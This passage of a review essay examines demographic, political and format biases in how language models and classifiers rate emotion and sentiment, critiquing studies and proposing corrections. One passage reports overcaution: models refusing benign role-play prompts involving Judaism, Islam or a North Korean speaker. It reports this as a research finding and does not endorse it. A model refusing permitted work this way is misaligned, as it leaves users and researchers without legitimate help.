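Six models did significantly better with advantaged users and one, Qwen2.5 7B, with disadvantaged users. Most of the gaps were small. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 2.7 points, less than one question out of 33, while adding even an advantaged profile lowered its accuracy by 10.8 points. Much of the lost accuracy may therefore come from distraction. An unrelated conversation before the questions lowered Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy from 69% to 44%, whereas profiles lowered it by less than two points.

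The researchers also built 81 profiles that combined age, gender, religion and race, and estimated the effect of each trait separately. The direction varied between models, as these effects on accuracy show (in percentage points):

| Trait, with its reference | Falls | Rises |
|---|---|---|
| Muslim, relative to Christian | Mistral Large 2 (−6.1), Qwen3 4B (−2.3) | None significant |
| Non-binary, relative to male | Qwen3 4B with reasoning (−3.0) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (+1.8), R1-Distill-Llama (+3.5) |
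| Aged 65 or over, relative to 35–64 | R1-Distill-Llama (−4.7) | Mistral Large 2 (+3.4), Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning (+2.0) |

On a second test, about what advice to give a user, the largest effect was Claude 3.7 Sonnet's −0.102 for women. The paper describes the outcome both as right or wrong and as a score from 1 to 4, so this could mean a drop of 10 percentage points or a tenth of a point. In further tests of three models, stating a user's income, education or disability had no significant effect on emotional understanding.

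Fang and colleagues reduced the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged users by training two small models with DPO to ignore irrelevant profiles. In Gemma 2 2B, the gap went from 5.5 points in favour of advantaged users to 2.3 points against them. The model's instruction-following score also fell from 59.5% to 55.4%.

### Answering as someone else

Most studies of nationality, religion and race use role-play. In *From Anger to Joy*, Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues (2025) repeated the ISEAR experiment with 110 nationalities and four models, including GPT-4o-mini. The models assigned shame more often to people from Asia-Pacific countries, and fear and joy more often to people from African countries. When the role also included a gender, the models assigned anger and shame more often to men, and sadness and fear more often to women.

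They also compared the models' answers with those of survey respondents from 16 countries. Accuracy ranged from 85% to 98% for joy, but from 20% to 65% for shame. The figures for gender and nationality together look unreliable. Specifying a man raised accuracy on anger by exactly 5 points in 15 of the 16 countries, and specifying a woman did the same for sadness in 15 of the 16. Real samples would be very unlikely to produce such uniform changes.

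Role-play can also make a model refuse to answer. In *Divine LLaMAs*, a study of emotion and religion, Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024) found that refusals rose sharply for Judaism and Islam. They attribute this to cultural bias and to the scarcity of language-processing research on religion. Safety training is another plausible cause, since developers teach models to refuse some requests on sensitive subjects. Kamruzzaman and colleagues report that Llama 3.2 3B even refused to answer as a North Korean whose father had come home after a long illness.

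Newer models still attribute different emotions to different groups. For *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*, AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki (2026) had GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Scout and Nemotron 3 Nano react to 600 news headlines as each of 12 people who differed in race, gender and age. The models rated their reactions on six scales, such as angry to calm. The researchers repeated each prompt with the options in every possible order and kept a rating only if at least four of the six answers agreed, so position bias is unlikely to explain the results.

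Of the 84 statistically significant differences between Black and White roles, 82 were more negative for the Black role. The models also mostly assigned more negative emotions to women than to men, and to Asian people than to White people. Telling the models that a false headline was false made most of their reactions more positive but did not remove the racial gap, which also remained for headlines unrelated to race. The study had no human respondents, so it cannot show how much of the difference real readers would share.

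In *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combined role-play with the naming task. GPT-4o wrote 20 scenarios for each of 135 emotion words, and Llama 3.1 405B completed sentences such as "As a woman, I think the emotion involved in this situation is". When it had no assigned identity, Llama named an emotion from the correct one of six broad groups 87.1% of the time. Accuracy was lower for female, Black, low-income and less educated roles than for male, White, high-income and highly educated ones. Llama often named shame when playing an Asian person and guilt when playing a Hindu. When playing a physically disabled person, it answered "frustration" in 26.5% of all cases.

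Llama received the same scenarios in every role, and the "correct" emotion was the one GPT-4o had been prompted to depict. These lower scores therefore mean that the role made Llama's answers match those emotions less well, not that Llama understands messages from underrepresented groups less well.

Some of those changes resembled differences between real people. Okawa and colleagues gave 60 participants one scenario per emotion word. Black participants were more likely to read fear as anger, and women were more likely to read anger as fear. Llama made the same errors in the corresponding roles, though the differences were larger among the humans. But only 16 participants were Black and two were Asian, so the study allows a rough comparison for Black people and practically none for Asian people.

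### Looking for the cause in the training data

Researchers often attribute these patterns to stereotypes in training text, but the role-play studies measured only the models' outputs. Kadan, Deepak P. and colleagues (2023), in *Blacks is to Anger as Whites is to Joy?*, had already searched four corpora for sentences containing both an emotion word and a word for a social group. They classified the emotion words as anger, fear, joy or sadness. The table shows some of the resulting percentages for each group.

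| Corpus | Anger: male / female | Sadness: male / female | Fear: Christian / Muslim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 12.1 / 13.4 | 34.5 / 30.7 | 9.8 / 17.0 |
| BookCorpus | 17.6 / 16.2 | 19.8 / 19.8 | 14.7 / 21.4 |
| WebText sample | 14.1 / 14.2 | 24.1 / 25.3 | 16.7 / 36.0 |
| C4 sample | 9.3 / 9.1 | 19.0 / 17.0 | 9.3 / 23.1 |

The four corpora do not show a simple pattern of angry men and sad women, and Wikipedia shows the reverse. Anger was at most 1.09 times as common with male words as with female words, but the five models in *Angry Men, Sad Women* attributed it to men 1.9 times as often as to women. The association between Muslims and fear is much stronger and appears in all four corpora, so training text is a more plausible source of religious stereotypes than of gendered anger.

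However, simple counts can miss a gendered pattern. In "She feared his anger", they would link both emotions to both genders, although only the woman is afraid and only the man is angry. The corpora are also the ones used to train older models, such as BERT and GPT-2, and the full training data for Llama 2 and GPT-4 has not been published.

Kadan and colleagues also found biased predictions in four older models that they had fine-tuned to detect emotions. In one example, the predicted emotion was joy for "White people are very ambitious as a whole" and anger for the same sentence about Black people. This bias may also come from the tweets used for fine-tuning, in which anger made up 52% of the emotion matches for African American terms and 23% for European American ones. The 52% figure is not very reliable because, judging by the published percentages, it seems to be based on only 46 matches.

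Herbert and colleagues came closer to testing a cause by fine-tuning one copy of Mistral 7B on 200 captions about women and another on 200 about men. They then gave both copies the same 1,000 captions, none of which mentioned gender. The copy trained on captions about women predicted suffering 79 times and fear 23 times, while the other copy predicted suffering 20 times and fear 59 times. Anger and sadness did not differ significantly. The experiment shows that a small set of labels can change a model's predictions, but not that gender caused the difference, because the two training sets described different scenes and the study did not compare two random sets of captions.

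Tracing the gender gaps fully to the training data would require a model whose training data is public, such as Olmo 3. Researchers would have to count who feels each emotion, not just which words share a sentence, and compare men and women in similar situations. They could then test whether the events with the largest gender gaps in the corpus also produce the largest gaps in the model, as Yahia and colleagues did for stereotyped sentences. Comparing checkpoints would help show when the pattern appears. Retraining a small model on data with the genders swapped in emotional passages would test the cause directly.

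The prompts also need testing. One of the role instructions in *Angry Men, Sad Women* required answers "in strict accordance with the nature of this identity", and the prompt specified only the person's gender. A model trained to follow instructions might therefore exaggerate a weak association between gender and emotion so that the role affects its answers. Running the same events through the base model and its assistant version, with and without that instruction, would show how much of the gender difference comes from the request to play a role.

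## Annotators' politics, English-language norms and answer formats in affect ratings

The role-play studies of gender and religion measured only models' outputs. Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues (2025), in *High risk of political bias in black box emotion inference models*, could also examine the training data, because they had collected the emotion labels and trained the model themselves. Their model, which rates the valence of Polish texts, gave lower scores to politicians from the governing coalition than to politicians from the opposition. The gap shrank when they retrained the model without the texts that named these politicians.

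### Twenty annotators and 24 politicians

The training data consisted of 10,000 short social media texts by journalists, politicians, campaign groups and ordinary users, chosen mostly for their emotional wording. Twenty psychology students labelled them, with five rating each text. Most of the students were women, and their average age was 24. They rated six emotions, plus valence and arousal (how calm or agitated a text is), on five-point scales. They were asked to rate the emotion they read in the text, not their own reaction. Agreement on valence was moderate, at 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

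The researchers fine-tuned a Polish version of RoBERTa on these ratings. The model's valence scores correlated at 0.87 with the annotators' on texts held back from training. The researchers then gave the model the names of 24 well-known politicians, first alone and then inside neutral and political sentences. A bare name expresses no emotion, so an unbiased model should score all the names about the same. The scores ranged from 42.3 to 56.6 out of 100.

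A regression estimated how much of this variation a politician's party and gender could explain. The table also shows how far the Civic Coalition, the main opposition group, scored above the governing coalition.

| Input | Variance explained: original | Retrained | Civic Coalition's lead: original | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names alone | 66.5% | 42.1% | 5.8 | 1.6 |
| Neutral sentences | 52.0% | 22.4% | 3.7 | 0.9 |
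| Political sentences | 66.2% | 10.4% | 2.3 | 0.8 |

These percentages are less impressive than they look, because the regression used five predictors for only 22 politicians (two others had no mentions in the training data). It would explain about 24% of the variance in random scores ($5/21$). Only two of the politicians were women, so the gender effect is very uncertain. Party alone explained 48.5% of the variance for bare names, with a *p*-value of 0.051. By the same standard, the retrained model's results for both kinds of sentence are no better than chance.

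Plisiecki and colleagues removed 459 texts, less than 6% of the training set, and retrained the model with the same settings. The result is good evidence that those texts contributed to the bias, but it does not show whether the texts themselves or their labels were responsible. The researchers blame the labels, partly because the average valence of the texts about a politician did not explain the model's score for that politician. But that average comes from the same annotators, so either a hostile tweet or a hostile annotator would lower it. To settle the question, annotators would have to label identical tweets with the politicians' names swapped. The researchers also did not train a control model with 459 random texts removed, so some of the change may be ordinary variation between training runs.

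The annotators' politics only partly match the result. In the preprint of the same study, Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues (2024) report a short questionnaire that 15 of the 20 annotators answered five months later. All 15 agreed that gay people should be free to live as they choose. On reducing income differences, five agreed, five disagreed and five neither agreed nor disagreed. When given only names, the model rated Confederation, a party on the right to far right, about three points higher than the New Left. If the annotators' social views had shaped the labels, the New Left should have scored far higher than Confederation. Dislike of the government would explain the pattern better than a general left-wing lean.

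The result applies most directly to models trained on emotion ratings, including large language models fine-tuned on them. It is much weaker evidence about general-purpose assistants, whose preference labels compare answers instead of rating emotions.

### Party names and models that label statements

General-purpose models are increasingly replacing human annotators. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) note that a model can label thousands of posts in minutes, and ask whether it follows the definitions researchers give it or its own. Party names are a convenient way to test this, because changing the name in a statement can change what a reader expects while the rest of the statement stays the same.

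Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, repeated an experiment published by Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer in 2018. In the original, ten people read 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos and decided whether each took a positive, negative or neutral stance. A statement either named no party or named one of four as its source, as in "We Greens stand for ...". In the new study, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two 70-billion-parameter Llama models labelled all five versions of every statement. The labels concern stance on immigration, not emotion, but sentiment analysis often uses the same three categories.

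The table gives the change in the models' labels, in percentage points, relative to the version without a party.

| Party named | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Human coders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greens (left) | +13.9 | −3.0 | −10.9 | More positive |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | +6.7 | −1.0 | −5.6 | No clear change |
| Freedom Party (far right) | −15.9 | −1.3 | +17.2 | More negative |

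Only the names of the two parties at the extremes affected people's ratings, whereas the name of the Social Democrats also affected the models' ratings. The name of the centre-right People's Party made the models' ratings slightly more negative, but the effect is so small that the difference from people's ratings could be due to chance.

It is less certain that models react more strongly than people. In an earlier version titled *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) put the effect of the Green label at 22 percentage points for people and 45.6 for models. The figure for models applies to a statement of average tone, for which the published coefficients imply that the models' chance of answering "positive" rises from about 14% to 60%. Over all 200 statements, the models' share of positive labels rose by only 13.9 points. The models also ran at a temperature of 0 and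 gave nearly the same answers each time. People are less consistent, and this difference alone makes a cue look more decisive for models.

The difference is clearer for neutral statements. When the Social Democrats' name appeared, GPT-4o changed 18% of its neutral labels to positive and none to negative. People changed about as many to positive as to negative, which looks more like ordinary inconsistency than a reaction to the party.

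Telling the models to ignore the party did not remove the effect, and the positive shift for the two left-leaning parties grew. However, the models showed no systematic differences between parties on 200 statements about less divisive topics. The researchers think the models draw on the contexts in which party names appear in pretraining text, but they had no access to that text.

Although a party cue can cause errors, it can also help a reader guess the meaning of an ambiguous sentence such as "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants", which could be friendly or hostile. The cue is useful to an analyst who wants to know what one speaker meant, but it is a serious problem when comparing the language of different parties, because the labels would partly reflect the party names given to the model.

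### Word ratings in three languages

Ordinary words also carry associations that vary between cultures. *Affective connotations according to LLMs* (Combs, Dametto and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings of words for social identities, behaviours, settings and traits by GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 with ratings by people in the United States, France and Germany. The models' ratings correlated strongly with the human ones but tended to be too extreme. The models generally did better in English, although this depended on the kind of word and the dimension of meaning.

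A strong correlation shows only that two sets of ratings rise and fall together. Suppose that people and two models rate five words from 1 (very negative) to 9 (very positive):

| Word | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funeral | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Queue | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Table | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Lunch | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Holiday | 7 | 9 | 6 |

Both models' ratings have a correlation of 1 with people's ratings. Model A stretches the scale, so it would double the difference between any two groups of texts. Model B rates everything one point too low. This error would cancel out in a comparison between groups, but it would put "table" on the negative side of the midpoint. If the shift occurred only in German, German texts would seem gloomier than equally cheerful English ones.

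In general, if a model's rating is $m = a + bh$, where $h$ is the human rating and $b$ is positive, the correlation is 1 whatever the values of $a$ and $b$. The concordance correlation coefficient corrects for this:

$$\rho_c = \frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(m,h)}{\mathrm{var}(m) + \mathrm{var}(h) + (\bar{m} - \bar{h})^2}.$$

It is 0.8 for both models in the example and reaches 1 only if the ratings are identical.

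High correlations across languages are also easier to achieve than they seem. *Cultural variations in sentiments* found that people's ratings of how good and how powerful things are correlate across 17 cultures, so a model that simply applied American ratings to German words would still agree fairly well with Germans. The better results in English may come from English's large share of the training data, but there are other possible explanations. For example, a model may have learned some ratings directly from the long lists of human-rated English words that researchers have published.

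Other studies also found differences in scale. In *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions* (2024), GPT-4o rated the valence of 13,914 English words. Its ratings correlated highly with people's, but the two distributions looked considerably different. *Limitations in cultural context* found that models classified sentiment in Chinese accurately but exaggerated its intensity.

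A model's ratings can be too extreme on average and still vary too little between simulated respondents. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025), GPT-4o's image ratings correlated with people's at 0.89 for valence and 0.81 for arousal, but its simulated participants resembled one another more than real ones did.

A good overall match can also hide large errors on sensitive topics. For *REGARD* (2026), people and two language models rated 300 Russian-language texts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models gave one text about Uzbeks in Kazakhstan a valence of 0.90, while people gave it 0.43. *REGARD* attributes the gap to the models responding to the text's diplomatic wording while people noticed its ambivalence. The text is one of the paper's examples of large disagreements, so it is not typical.

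### The same headline on two kinds of scale

Answer format can matter as much as language. Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, had five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, judge 213 news headlines while playing survey respondents with varied backgrounds. The models either rated each headline from 1 to 6 or chose between two answers. The researchers counted ratings of 4 to 6 as positive.

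| Answer format | Headlines judged positive |
|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 6 | 39.9% |
| "K" or "L", with the meanings swapped in half the trials | 24.6% |
| "Is this headline positive?" | 23.2% |
| "Is this headline negative?" | 59.3% |

When the answer options were the meaningless letters "K" and "L", the share of headlines the models rated positive fell by 15 points. Reversing a yes-or-no question changed the share by 36 points, because the models tended to answer "No" when asked if a headline was negative. This label-word bias cannot explain the drop with "K" and "L".

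Eight people had rated the same headlines on a seven-point scale. Compared with their ratings, the models' numerical ratings had no significant overall tilt, but their choices between "positive" and "negative" leaned negative. The estimated shift would lower a 50% chance of answering "positive" to about 29%. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval running from almost no shift to one nearly twice as large. The shift also varied greatly between models.

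A second experiment used 210 statements of opinion. The models supported 74.5% of them when answering on a scale from 0 to 10, but 60.7% when answering yes or no. They supported 65.7% when 1 meant support and 0 meant opposition, and 58.7% when the numbers were reversed. The models do not seem to have learned this lower support in binary formats from people. Lu and colleagues cite a survey of Honduran households in which people were 13% more likely to say yes in the binary format.

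Both experiments used a temperature of 0, so decoding may account for part of the shift.

### Neutral texts read as emotional

A two-way choice forces a model to call a neutral text positive or negative, but many models do so even when they can answer "neutral". Chen, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *To Labor is Not to Suffer*, gave five language models 7,323 tweets and 12,748 Reddit comments that human annotators had labelled neutral. The table shows the percentage of these texts that each model called positive or negative. RoBERTa, the comparison model, had been fine-tuned on the tweet dataset.

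| Model | Tweets: positive | Tweets: negative | Reddit: positive | Reddit: negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 14.3 | 13.0 | 14.0 | 43.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 29.1 | 33.3 | 17.1 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.2 | 26.5 | 26.1 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 39.6 | 39.1 | 10.6 | 80.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 63.5 | 21.9 | 32.8 | 42.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.7 | 35.5 | 25.8 | 60.4 |

Errors of this size can make evenly divided opinion seem to lean clearly one way. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 posts are neutral, 200 positive and 200 negative. A model that labels half of the neutral posts positive and a quarter negative, and labels every other post correctly, would report 500 positive posts and 350 negative ones.

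Chen and colleagues attribute the errors to associations between kinds of words and emotions. GPT-3.5 labelled "I'm surprised that it will be Monday tomorrow" negative, with the explanation that the speaker was not looking forward to the working week. In the Reddit comments, DeepSeek was more likely to label a neutral text negative if it contained more words about work (a correlation of 0.77). In the tweets, Gemma produced more false positives when there were more words about leisure (0.74). These correlations overstate how well the words predict individual errors, because the researchers grouped the texts and used each group's average error rate. They say they have not shown a causal link.

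The human labels are also questionable, since a reader could reasonably hear some dismay in the Monday example. RoBERTa's error rate on neutral texts rose from 27% on tweets to 57% on Reddit, so part of its advantage came from learning how neutrality was labelled in one dataset. The exact rates may not be reliable either. A smaller test in the same paper gives Llama 3 an F1 score of 0.59 on neutral tweets, which requires recognising at least 42% of them, but the main results for Llama 3.1 imply 24%. The model version or settings may explain the difference.

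Models also struggle with neutral texts in other datasets, but they do not always make the same kind of error. *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B labelled 70.1% of neutral Turkish texts positive, yet classified 70.8% of all texts correctly. *Large Language Models' Varying Accuracy in Recognizing Risk-Promoting and Health-Supporting Sentiments* (2025) found that models judging posts about vaccination and tobacco products were least accurate on neutral messages, but that most of their errors were labelling a message neutral when it took a side.

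### Checks before trusting a rating

Swapping names is the easiest check. An analyst comparing politicians can put each name into the same few dozen sentences and score them all. If changing the name alone moves the score by six points, a six-point gap between real texts about two politicians means little. Reversing the question, from "is this positive?" to "is this negative?", tests the answer format in the same way. Hiding the names removes the cue but also some context. *Reducing social biases in text-based emotion prediction* (2026) applies the Polish test to a model designed to ignore names.

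Swapping names in a text shows that a name affects the score, but not which score is right. To judge that, the analyst needs labels from the people concerned, such as German speakers for German words or supporters of several parties for political texts. Plisiecki and colleagues point out that balancing annotators on every trait would require a very large team. Balancing them on the one trait under study is more practical, and reporting each group's labels separately shows where the groups disagree. What the models are compared with also matters. Iaroshenko and Loukachevitch (2026), in *Emotional Lexicons*, compared models' ratings of Russian words with native speakers' ratings and with an expert-compiled lexicon.

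With a few hundred such labels, an analyst can plot the full distribution of the model's ratings beside the human one and estimate $a$ and $b$ in the formula above. Dividing $m - a$ by $b$ then undoes a shift or a stretch. For Model A, $a$ is −5 and $b$ is 2, so its rating of 9 for "holiday" becomes 7 again. The correction needs separate estimates for each language, and it cannot recover differences between texts that the model has given the same highest or lowest rating.

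For categories such as anger, the analyst needs two error rates for each group. If a model detects a share $t$ of the angry texts and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, the true share of angry texts follows from the observed share $o$:

$$s = \frac{o - f}{t - f}.$$

Suppose a model labels 30% of group A's texts and 20% of group B's as angry, and detects 80% of the angry texts in both groups. If it wrongly labels 20% of group A's non-angry texts as angry but only 5% of group B's, the true shares of angry texts are about 17% for A and 20% for B, the reverse of the order the model's labels suggest. This correction depends on accurate error rates. With 200 non-angry texts per group, a false positive rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, which is enough to change the order again.
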